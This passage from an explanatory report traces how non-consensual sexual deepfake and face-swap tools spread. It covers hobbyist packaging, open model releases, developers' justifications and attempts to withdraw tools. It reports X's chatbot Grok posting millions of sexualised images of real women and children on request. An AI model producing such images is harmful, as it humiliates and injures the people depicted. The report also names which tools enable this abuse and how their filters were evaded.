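People can also make such pictures without open models. In January 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok runs on its owner's computers, so the owner could have blocked the requests.

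### What it does to the people depicted

Ding and Suresh report that victims of fake images suffer mental and physical harm, damaged reputations, financial costs and broken relationships. Their evidence comes from interviews and testimony, including a study in several countries by Asher Flynn and colleagues. Despite this evidence, some makers tell themselves that a fake can't hurt anyone. One, whom Ding and Suresh quote, argued that a woman could simply say the picture wasn't of her.

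Many nudifiers label their pictures as AI-generated, but the label doesn't undo the humiliation of having colleagues or classmates pass them around. The public seems to agree. In a 2021 study by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, people thought pornographic deepfakes were no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

Surveys suggest that many teenagers have come across the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a sexual deepfake. Neither figure measures how many teenagers have been depicted, because a whole school can hear about one incident, and "experience" can mean seeing a picture as well as being in it.

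Victims also have to do much of the work of getting the pictures removed. They must find each copy, report it and often explain it to strangers. Ding and Suresh note that some lack the money or strength for this, or don't want to deal with the police. Others keep silent because people blame them for what happened. Many withdraw from the internet altogether, which for a journalist, politician or student can mean giving up part of her work or social life.

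## What did hobbyists add to the work of laboratories and companies?

Hobbyists made other people's models cheaper and easier to use, gathered the pictures and recordings the models needed, and taught newcomers. They invented few of the methods behind these tools and trained few of the base models. The table lists who did most of the work at each layer. Face swapping has two rows because the 2017 method and the later one-photograph method have different origins.

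| | Method | Trained model | Packaging | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original face swap | An anonymous hobbyist, using professional software libraries | Users, who trained one for each pair of people | Hobbyists (FakeApp, Faceswap, DeepFaceLab) | Hobbyist forums, including MrDeepFakes |
| One-photograph face swap | Researchers and InsightFace | InsightFace | Hobbyists (roop, FaceFusion) and criminal suppliers (Haotian AI) | Hobbyists, and Haotian AI's paid technicians |
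| Singing-voice conversion | Speech researchers | Researchers for the content encoder, fans for each voice | Hobbyists (so-vits-svc, RVC) | Fans on Discord |
| Fan-made image models | CompVis, Google, Boston University and Microsoft | CompVis, Runway, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, with add-ons by fans | Hobbyists, and companies such as Civitai | Fans on Civitai and 4chan |

The claim that these capabilities "emerged outside labs" is therefore mostly wrong about methods and base models. The best evidence for it is the original face swap, because the first widely available program came from an amateur, the Reddit user "deepfakes". He may have worked out the shared-encoder arrangement himself or adapted it from a research paper, but he built the program with Google's TensorFlow. Later hobbyists depended on professionals much more heavily. Roop could not swap faces without InsightFace's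 weights, and a fan's LoRA does not work without the Stable Diffusion or Flux model that it modifies.

The claim that hobbyists turned entertainment tools into attack capabilities is much closer to the truth for packaging, the work of making existing models easier to use. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that Stable Diffusion was not very accessible on its own and that early misusers mostly made pictures of celebrities. Volunteers soon produced easier interfaces, ready-made workflows and more efficient versions, which let people without technical skill make pictures of almost anyone. Kamachee and colleagues call this software the final breakthrough towards widespread use and misuse. They overstate the amateurs' part a little by counting DreamBooth, which came from Google Research and Boston University, as a community tool.

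Hobbyists also did a great deal of tedious data work. Forum members compiled facesets, My Little Pony fans labelled clips, and Danbooru users labelled pictures. A company would have had to pay for this work, and few would have openly collected actresses' faces for use in pornography.

Companies supply more of the finished product in AI video. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* reports that people made most of the abusive videos with mainstream tools from companies that had raised millions of dollars in venture capital. These tools needed only one photograph and a typed request. Other people used free but more complicated workflows built on big technology companies' models. A large community of hobbyists supplied the guides, extra software and specialised models for these workflows.

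### Why they worked for free

Research on user innovation offers an explanation that predates deepfakes. The economist Eric von Hippel studied *lead users*, people who need something before most of the market does and expect to benefit greatly from having it. They often make it themselves instead of waiting for a manufacturer, and many then give the design away, which researchers call *free revealing*.

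A fan who wants to hear a particular anime character sing a particular pop song probably can't buy the recording from a company. If the fan writes a program to make it, the fan gets the song and loses nothing when other people copy the code. Some of those people may report faults, improve the program or train another voice the fan wanted. The tiny tips on Civitai and the free facesets on MrDeepFakes are consistent with this explanation.

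In *Harnessing the Hackers*, Flowers (2006) extends the idea to users whom manufacturers would rather stop. He defines *outlaw users* as individuals who oppose or ignore the limits set by products, technical standards or laws. His examples are people who modify games and consoles, share music files or break into computers. A skilled few write the software that a much larger group uses, and the internet gives those few an influence out of proportion to their number. Flowers suggests that challenge and curiosity may drive this work more than money. He also notes that many outlaw users hide their identities because they risk legal action.

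Deepfake communities fit this description closely, with a few pseudonymous developers such as Iperov and thousands of visitors who asked one question and left. The sexual use also has a precedent in game modification, where hobbyists undressed fictional women well before they had software that could do it to real people. Flowers mentions that the games industry tried to suppress Nude Raider, an unauthorised modification of the computer game about the fictional heroine Lara Croft.

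Flowers was mainly interested in how companies could use outlaws' work. Counter-Strike began in 1999 as an amateur modification of the game Half-Life. Half-Life's developer, Valve, later acquired the modification and hired its lead creator. Napster, a file-sharing service with 26.4 million users at its peak in 2001, showed demand for downloaded music that Apple's iTunes later met legally. But people who give their work away have no say in who uses it. A criminal supplier can take free software without hiring anybody and charge for installation and support.

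User innovation theory explains why amateurs keep making such tools and giving them away, but it is less helpful about harm. In most of Flowers's cases, the injured party is a supplier, such as a record company that loses sales or a console maker that loses control of its machine. InsightFace lost little when hobbyists spread a model it had put online for free. The harm fell on the women in the videos, who had no dealings with the users or the supplier. The theory covers firms and their customers, so it doesn't account for third parties whose faces are used in this way.

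### From release to abuse

The table below gives the dates of four steps for each line of tools. Cells are blank where good evidence is missing, and intervals are measured from the first release.

| | First release | Easy tool | First documented harm | Paid service for abuse or fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original face swap | 2 November 2017 | 8 January 2018, FakeApp (67 days) | 2 November 2017 (0 days) | Requests for paid work by 7 February 2018 (at most 97 days) |
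| One-photograph face swap | | 2023, roop | | By October 2023, Haotian AI |
| Singing-voice conversion | | 17 March 2023, so-vits-svc fork | July 2023, clone of Erica Lindbeck's character | |
| Fan-made image models | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | September 2022, DreamBooth (about 1 month) | | By September 2023, nudifier websites (about 13 months) |

The first row has the best dates. The Reddit forum opened on 2 November 2017, and FakeApp appeared 67 days later, on 8 January 2018. The count starts with the forum's first videos, so if the user "deepfakes" shared his code after that, beginners waited less than 67 days for an app that could run it. The abuse began with those first videos, and FakeApp let many more people take part.

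Forum members were also asking for paid work before Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, although these requests don't prove that anyone made a sale.

The evidence for the other rows is weaker. Haotian AI was taking payments by October 2023, but the evidence that it used inswapper comes from a copy Joseph Cox bought in 2026, and the 2023 version may have worked differently. The link between Lindbeck's case and a singing program is an inference. September 2023 is when Graphika counted visitors to nudifier websites, some of which may have opened much earlier or used older technology. The first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, but that doesn't prove anyone made an abusive picture with it, so that cell is blank.

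The dates for easy tools are fairly reliable because developers announce their releases. Criminals seldom announce anything except to customers, so the dates in the last two columns mostly record when a victim, journalist or researcher noticed a problem. The real delays were probably shorter.

### What companies chose to release

Hobbyists can adapt only the models they can obtain, so a company's decision about what to release may matter more than anything hobbyists do afterwards. Kamachee and colleagues argue this by comparing two image models from 2022.

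OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the weights private. It reported that it had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

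Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights. Its training data came from a loosely filtered collection of web pictures that included sexual material and images of child abuse. Nobody could enforce the model's licence, and users could switch off its filter for sexual output. Communities devoted to non-consensual images formed around the model within months. Kamachee and colleagues also note that reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those figures cover every kind of generative AI, including text, and part of the rise may come from better reporting.

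Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion make a better comparison than Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one choice. Both versions had open weights, but Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched for images on Civitai using three explicit terms and got at least 179,345 results for version 1 and its derivatives, compared with 128 for version 2. They also counted 37,075 sexual models based on version 1, 199 times the 186 based on version 2.

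These ratios overstate the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular for everything. Version 1 had 49 sexual models for every 100 others, and version 2 had 20. This implies about 75,700 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, a roughly 81-fold difference. Most of the 199-fold difference in sexual models therefore reflects general popularity, and a factor of about two and a half is specific to sexual content.

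On the other hand, the filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't generate sexual content. Another complained that it also handled celebrities and artists poorly. Users could reject version 2 because they still had version 1, and a safer release does little to reduce abuse while a more permissive one is available for free.

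Kamachee and colleagues then found ten families of open video models that had each been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in a month. In late 2025 they searched for the names of these models on six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual. They also searched Civitai and a site that keeps copies of Civitai's models. The table gives the four families they consider disproportionately sexual. The first figure is the family's share of sexual results, and the figure in brackets is its share of all other results.

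| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | under 1% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is clearly the most important model. On Reddit its share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the others. On Civitai it accounted for nearly all the videos, sexual or not, so its large share of the sexual ones reflects its general popularity there. The evidence against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is weak, because each had a larger share of the sexual results than of the others in only one of the three searches. Search results are also a crude measure, since people can mention a model without using it.

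A larger limitation, which Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge, is that they counted sexual content in general and assumed that models popular for making it would also be popular for making abusive material. Much of the content they counted may show invented people or consenting adults. They used this proxy because searching for abusive material would have been ethically and legally hazardous, and because its makers tend to hide it. They also considered whether cartoons might distort the results, but none of the ten model families seemed to specialise in them.

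The 4chan study by Cui and colleagues separately supports the claim about Wan, since their detector attributed most of the board's videos to that model. Those videos were fakes of real people, so this evidence doesn't depend on the proxy, but the detector may have misattributed some of them.

Developers disclosed very little about what they had done to prevent abuse. In the technical reports on the ten families, four developers mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. Alibaba was one of the four, so some filtering is evidently not enough to prevent abuse. No report described a staged release or a test of what the model could do after users fine-tuned it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

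Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable video models without effective filtering or later safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm." They also hold responsible the sites that distribute models designed for abuse. They argue that restraint by the next developer would still help, even though Wan is already on thousands of computers, because small obstacles deter casual users, many of whom are teenagers in this case. They cite research that found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%.

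The reply is reasonable, but piracy is an imperfect comparison. A pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no legal substitute and may look harder for a tool. Stable Diffusion's history also suggests that people go back to an older model when a new one won't produce what they want. Restraint probably helps most when a new model would be much better than anything already free, as Stable Diffusion was in August 2022.

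### When companies needed no help

A company that keeps a model's weights private has the power to prevent abuse, but it still has to use that power. Grok, X's chatbot, is the clearest example. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children on X with requests for Grok to undress them, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

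Estimates of how many of the images were sexual depend on the definition. The New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted men and children as well as women, and estimated three million after classing 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate collection of over 20,000 images.

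Conger and colleagues compare the counts for Grok with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes. The comparison shows how fast the abuse happened, but it mixes different kinds of material. MrDeepFakes held pornographic videos that often took hours to make, while the Grok counts include pictures of people in swimwear.

Hobbyists supplied none of the four layers in the Grok case. The company had the model, the interface and an audience of millions, and users only had to type a sentence. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) relays a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

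X could also reduce the abuse quickly once it decided to. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said it would stop Grok's account on X from making images of real people in revealing clothes. These limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Kamachee and colleagues examined Grok's video generator in November 2025. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in their Reddit sample but a larger share of the other results, so by their measure it was less of a concern than Wan. A month later, people were misusing Grok's image editor on a vast scale. Evidently, a closed product's popularity among makers of pornography did not reliably predict what its ordinary users would do.

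The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 was a much smaller operation. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a ruling by the American telecommunications regulator, describes how the recording was made. At 8:57 on the morning of 20 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew about AI. The magician used the website of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions in an imitation of President Biden's voice 76 minutes later. He received $150.

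The next day, a calling company that Kramer had hired placed 9,581 calls urging New Hampshire voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. The FCC fined him $6 million for placing the calls under someone else's telephone number. The recording has been traced to a company's product rather than a hobbyist's. Pindrop, a detection company, matched it to ElevenLabs' speech generator, which NBC News reported the magician had used. A singing-voice program would have taken more work, because someone would have had to train it on Biden's voice and then read the script aloud.

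The community involved in making the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in the same month didn't need to write any software. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* dates the incident to 24 January 2024 and says the images drew more than 45 million views on X before their removal. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traces them to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, Microsoft's free image generator. Microsoft supplied every layer except the fourth, the support and audience that members gave one another.

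The original report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, called Designer "at least one tool" that the group used, so some of the images may have come from other tools. Designer ran on DALL-E 3, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*. This means the successor to the model that Kamachee and colleagues present as the careful one was probably involved in the most widely seen case of its time. Microsoft tightened Designer's restrictions soon after the report, an option that developers of open-weight models don't have.

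### What one release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds to what existing tools already allowed. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without the release, and existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain or assumed.

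Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also did their own analysis of altered intimate images. Before open image models arrived, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models added considerable risk, because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person and then share the fine-tuned models with people who had no expertise. The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

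Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps for large open models, but the steps also work for a hobby release such as roop, the one-click face swapper from 2023. The threat is a person with little technical skill who wants to put an acquaintance's face into a sexual video or pose as someone else. Before roop, that person could learn DeepFaceLab and collect thousands of pictures, or pay a maker on MrDeepFakes. Someone who could program could also run InsightFace's inswapper directly. People were protected mainly by accident, because most had too few photographs online and most would-be abusers lacked the patience.

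How much risk roop added depends on what it is compared with. Roop was a large step from DeepFaceLab because it needed only one photograph and no training, but both advantages came from InsightFace's model, inswapper. Compared with inswapper alone, roop added only an easy way to run it. That is a small technical contribution, but it matters a great deal in practice because far more people can click a button than write a script.

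Direct evidence of what people did with roop is scarce. Nobody has counted its victims, and the timing suggests a link to scam calls but doesn't prove one. Defending against it was hard because nobody could withdraw the code or the weights once they were released.

The most important assumption is how soon someone else would have written a similar program if roop's author hadn't. It probably wouldn't have taken long, because the weights were free and the demand was obvious. If so, roop's marginal risk consists mainly of the harm people did with it before a substitute would have appeared. That period could have been weeks or many months. ReActor can't be used to estimate it, because ReActor began as a copy of roop.

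## How do the developers justify their work, and can they limit misuse?

The assumption that somebody else would soon have written roop is also a common defence among people who make such tools. Widder and colleagues heard it, and several others, when they interviewed eleven members of an open-source deepfake project. The project's leaders helped write the interview invitation and posted it on their chat server, and all the participants knew that a researcher was asking about ethics. Their answers are good evidence of how a fairly conscientious group explains itself, but weaker evidence of what its members do.

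### Freedom to run the code for any purpose

Members of the Free Software movement believe anyone should be able to run a program for any purpose, a principle they call *Freedom 0*. The project's leaders adopted this principle when they rewrote the original Reddit code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. One leader said this left the project with "very limited control" over its users.

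Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who complained about the licence had helped to choose it. Changing the licence now would be hard, because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have to agree. Members also had practical reasons to keep the code open. A moderator thought that closing it would "kill the project", partly because volunteers would help less.

But the GPL restricts developers less than the leaders implied. Developers can't use it to forbid a particular use of their software, but they can refuse to support that use, and they can build in a filter. Roop had the same licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, and Roop's project page claimed that it included measures against nudity. Other people may remove such a filter, but the licence still allows developers to add one.

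Openness makes some harms easier to prevent. One participant described a closed-source face-swapping app in which the maker had hidden code that mined cryptocurrency on customers' computers. In an open project, anyone can look for such code. Widder and colleagues call this kind of harm an *implementation harm*, which better code can fix. A sexual deepfake of a colleague is a *use-based harm*. The program that made it may have worked perfectly, and reading its code doesn't reveal what people do with it on their own computers.

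### Would somebody else have built it?

Many participants thought deepfake software would keep improving whatever they did, because the original code had already spread widely. One leader believed people had probably used the project's software to try to influence an election. He said they would otherwise have used another app, and that such tools would have appeared without him. DeepNude's creator, who called himself Alberto, made the same argument in 2019 about his undressing app, according to TechYes' *Deepnude shuts down deepfake nude ai app women*, a copy of a Verge article.

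They were right that closing one project would not have ended face swapping, but their argument leaves out how much one person's work can speed up a tool's arrival and make it easier to use. InsightFace published a way to run inswapper with a single line of code on 28 November 2022, according to its release history as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Although the weights were free and the code was simple, the GitHub page for roop, the best-known one-click tool, dates from six months later, on 28 May 2023. A substitute for roop might have arrived sooner, since interest was growing and less popular programs may have appeared in between.

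The argument that the project made no difference to abuse also conflicts with the project's purpose. One developer said he wanted to take an impenetrable area of computer science and make it "as accessible as possible for people". If he succeeded, the project enabled some people to make deepfakes they couldn't have made otherwise, and some of those deepfakes were probably abusive.

If every developer continues because they expect the others to, nobody stops, and the expectation is partly self-fulfilling. Participants recognised that stopping would require agreement among volunteers, companies and governments that had no way of coordinating, and they saw this as a reason to continue.

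### Paint, Photoshop and DeepFaceLive

One contributor said that blaming the project for a deepfake was like blaming the people who make paint and canvas for an offensive picture. Others compared the software to Photoshop, although one conceded that face swapping had more potential to harm people.

The comparison with paint leaves out how much of the work a face swapper does. A painter needs years of practice to produce a likeness, but a face swapper produces one for the user. Widder and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that a tool's design encourages some uses and makes others harder. Developers choose which tasks their tools make easy, even though they don't choose what each user makes.

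People made similar arguments in public after a man asked DeepFaceLive's developers in February 2022 to stop their work. In a GitHub discussion thread, *Stop developing this technology*, he wrote that scammers using this kind of technology had defrauded his parents. He didn't say which program they used, so any link to DeepFaceLive is at most an inference. The developers may not have been among those who replied. Several commenters asked whether he also wanted to ban cars, guns or telephones, and one told him to learn to recognise fakes. Another objected that children, elderly people and anyone too tired to be vigilant could not be expected to do that.

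A year later, someone in the thread pointed out that the project still listed MrDeepFakes as one of its top communities. That listing weakens the claim of neutrality. Unlike a paint manufacturer, who has no say in what customers paint, the people who ran DeepFaceLive's page decided where to send beginners for help.

### Getting the public used to fakes

Some participants argued that more deepfakes would make people safer. They reasoned that if satire and film jokes taught everyone that video can be faked, fewer people would fall for a serious fake. One participant imagined a world where only a few wealthy experts had Photoshop, and thought people there would be much easier to fool with a doctored photograph.

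This *inoculation* argument is plausible for political hoaxes, but the participants offered no evidence for it, and Widder and colleagues did not test it. General suspicion of videos does little for the women in sexual deepfakes, who suffer whether or not viewers believe the videos are real. It can also discredit genuine evidence. Members of the Data Ethics Club, a group that discussed the study with Widder, noted that victims of domestic violence already struggle to get evidence and that deepfakes could cast doubt on it. But a commenter in the DeepFaceLive thread thought blackmail would become harder once anyone could dismiss a real intimate picture as a fake. That could help some victims, though a threat to send pictures to someone's family may work even if the family doubts they are real.

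Other participants found it reassuring that most deepfakes were bad. A leader said that poor quality effectively labelled them as fake, but he and his colleagues were working to improve it. But another participant said it would be scary if everyone could eventually make convincing fakes on a phone.

### Would a filter stop anyone?

The leaders discussed adding an image-recognition filter to block pornography, or a watermark to identify the program's output. They decided against restrictions because anyone could edit the code to remove them. One leader also expected users to move to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderators. Other participants felt that forcing a restriction on people would mean invading their computers.

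One participant disagreed. He said that people who wanted to make abusive pornography weren't interested in how the software worked: "They just want the end result." He thought built-in restrictions would stop a lot of them, though they wouldn't stop very good programmers. A minor contributor suspected that the developers deliberately kept the program awkward to put off such people, but that is hard to reconcile with the developers' stated wish to make it accessible.

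The dissenting participant was probably right about most users' skills, but only one skilled person has to remove a restriction if everyone else can download the result. DeepNude's free version, for example, covered its pictures with a watermark, and the $50 version stamped "FAKE" in a corner, according to a July 2019 Cisco blog post. Soon after the app was withdrawn, anonymous sellers offered a copy for $20 and said they had removed the watermarks, according to TechYes' *Deepnude ai deepfake app copies easily accessible available online*.

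A filter can still deter people, because to avoid it they have to find an altered copy and trust a stranger's file, which may contain malware more harmful than a cryptocurrency miner. But as with the filtered version of Stable Diffusion, it has less effect when people can use an unrestricted alternative, as they could with DeepFaceLab at the time of the interviews.

Another participant pointed out that some deepfake apps process pictures on a company's server, where the company can check each one. Developers have no equivalent way to check pictures processed by a program that runs entirely on the user's computer.

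### Refusing to help

The project's leaders tried to limit misuse mainly by withholding support. They published a statement against unethical uses and allowed only "safe for work" discussion. Anyone who discussed sexual content on the chat server faced an immediate ban. One leader had no objection to pornography between consenting adults, but said he could not tell whether a request concerned a man's willing wife or a neighbour's child, and he didn't want to spend his time finding out.

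Refusing to help could limit misuse somewhat because so many beginners needed help, but they could go to MrDeepFakes instead, or ask this project a technical question without saying what it was for. The leaders knew this, and one said that people making such videos were not going to tell him.

Crash reports sometimes showed the developer that a user had been making pornography. He said he tried not to read those parts. He accepted that someone could argue for banning these users, but the reports were useful and he wanted "to make the software better."

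A ban would not have stopped the program from running on those users' computers, but it would have cut them off from the project's help, the only penalty the leaders had. The reports were also unusually good evidence of misuse, because they didn't depend on anyone admitting to it. He used them only to fix faults, which let people who broke the project's rules help improve the program for everyone, including themselves.

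Not all members agreed with the rules. Some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

### Pressure from Google and GitHub

The project adopted its public rules partly because it was becoming hard to find. After the press associated it with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login wall and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statement was a response to the delisting and the login wall. Another remembered the leaders simply agreeing on it. Both may be right, since the leaders may have already shared these views when outside pressure led them to publish them.

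To get the login wall removed, a leader worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct. This cleaned up the project's pages and probably made it less welcoming to abusers, but it didn't change what the software could do. That leader's colleagues cared about how the project looked to strangers. One leader said he wouldn't "feel particularly bad" about a use he disagreed with, but would be bothered if it went viral with the project's name attached.

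Concern for reputation restrains developers less when their audience approves of the abuse. The leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic site for support and had apparently escaped similar treatment. The description fits DeepFaceLab. Vice found that DeepFaceLab's main developer had shared a collection of a celebrity's face images on MrDeepFakes, even though the celebrity was on the site's own blacklist.

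Widder and colleagues suggest that platforms should publish clear rules and apply them consistently to similar projects. They also propose that projects teach users what sexual deepfakes do to victims, and that researchers study *Ethical Source* licences, which restrict harmful uses. They offer these as ideas to test.

### What InsightFace's licence can do

InsightFace had released inswapper for non-commercial research only. When Joseph Cox asked about inswapper's presence in Haotian AI, InsightFace replied that criminal use violated the purpose and spirit of its licence. It also said it could not control what anonymous people did with research code after publication, according to Chongluadao's translation of the report.

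The licence does affect businesses that want to stay within the law. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers for making AI images, says the restrictions prevent it from hosting or distributing inswapper. Hugging Face blocked a copy of the model at the original author's request and posted the notice *Access to this model has been disabled*. But RunDiffusion's customers can still upload the model themselves, so the licence shifted responsibility to them without ending the use. Haotian AI, which already sells to scammers, has much less reason to worry about breaching copyright.

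InsightFace has more control over the models it never released. Its *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* page says that customers can use its two newest high-quality models only through the company's own service and cannot download the weights, so the company can refuse a customer or cut one off later. It also has a commercial reason for this arrangement. The same page promotes inswapper as the "de facto standard" for open-source face swapping. Hobby programs such as roop did much to make that free model popular, and its popularity helps advertise the paid ones.

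### Withdrawing a tool

After a Motherboard article made DeepNude famous in June 2019, its creators tried to withdraw the app, taking it down within days. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes their explanation: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high". Inquirer's *‘DeepNude’ app for ‘undressing’ women shut down after flak* (2019) quotes their statement that they had launched it several months earlier for "entertainment" and "greatly underestimated" demand. Cisco's post gives it only four days on the market, perhaps counting from a later release.

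The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, said that indulging predatory fantasies was DeepNude's intended use, not a misuse of it, and predicted that people would go on using copies of the app, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019), an AFP report. *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), published by The Register, reported that by 2 July people were sharing cracked copies and trying to rebuild the program from its code. GitHub removed versions of the source code on 9 July.

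Thalen, in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*, reports that DeepNude's creators had expected copies to circulate and said only that they didn't want to be the ones selling them. Harin (2019), in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, says that one of the repositories GitHub removed belonged to the app's creator. If so, he helped to give the program away even though he had stopped selling it.

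Roop was a much more popular project, but its author abandoned it. In a notice that survives in copies of the project page, he wrote that while he was on a break in July and August 2023, a developer with permission to edit the project put a "problematic video" in its documentation, and that it stayed there for two weeks before someone alerted him. He called this a complete breach of trust and said he had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

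By May 2025 the official notice mentioned only the lack of interest or time. The shorter version doesn't contradict the longer one, but readers would no longer learn that ethics played a part in the decision. Ecosyste.ms lists the project's last change as 19 August 2024, about a year after the video, although that change may have been to the notice rather than the program.

The episode shows how little oversight a volunteer project can have. Roop depended on one person's spare time, and while he was away nobody else dealt with a video on the project's own pages. He would have found it far harder to notice what strangers were doing with the program at home.

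Roop remained in use after he left. According to the notice, the software still worked, and by May 2025 GitHub users had forked it 6,742 times. The developer of one fork, roop-unleashed, was still updating it on 30 December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Roop's author did remove the page's referral of beginners to a "very helpful" Discord community, a change that resembles the other project's refusal to help.

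Users can also resist a withdrawal that the developer didn't choose. After Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025, users organised on Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The uploaders were not necessarily the original makers, so a maker who regretted a model and deleted it from Civitai could still have found it on Hugging Face.

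## Could the misuse have been forecast, and what could be forecast next?

By 2020, forecasters had predicted most of this misuse in outline. They expected fake faces and voices to become cheap and convincing, and people with little skill to make them. They were worse at predicting who would be harmed. Many ranked elections as the top concern, but most of the documented harm has come from fake sexual images of women and girls and from fraud against ordinary people.

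### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considers what people might do with AI within about five years. The report grew out of an Oxford workshop in February 2017, nine months before the first Reddit deepfakes. It presents its scenarios as plausible examples and warns that some might never happen.

Several of the misuses that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 later occurred. They saw "no obvious reason" why imitated voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones. In 2019, criminals reportedly used an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice to request $243,000 in a fraud involving a British energy company, according to Recorded Future's *The Business of Fraud* (2021). The 2018 scenarios also included fake videos of national leaders. In March 2022, a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president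 telling his soldiers to surrender, though it was too crude to fool many people.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was half right about video calls. It suggested that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". DeepFaceLive provided the visual disguise in 2021, and Haotian AI was selling one to scammers by October 2023, eight months after the paper's five-year forecast period ended. With both tools, a person rather than a chatbot still did the talking.

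Brundage and colleagues' general reasoning has held up better than their individual scenarios. They argued that when an attack becomes easier, more people can carry it out, and attackers can pick targets who were not worth the effort before. This describes well what happened when face swapping went from needing thousands of photographs to needing one. They also had an example of hobby technology used as a weapon, since the Islamic State had carried out aerial attacks with cheap hobbyist drones.

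Deepfakes appeared while Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report, which discusses them under political security. The paragraph mentions "adult videos" but not the women in them, although sexual abuse was the one harm that had already happened. Brundage and colleagues instead treated the realism of the fakes as an early sign that people would stop trusting video.

### Chesney and Citron on deepfakes

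The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron paid much more attention to those women. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be female, as Han and colleagues later confirmed for MrDeepFakes. The prediction was fairly safe, because women were already the main victims of cyberstalking and other non-consensual pornography.

They also had early evidence that women who were not public figures were at risk. They quoted a Discord user who said he had made a "pretty good" video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs on her social media pages, though experienced makers recommended at least 3,000. Anyone who read the forums in 2018 could have seen that having few photographs online would not protect everybody.

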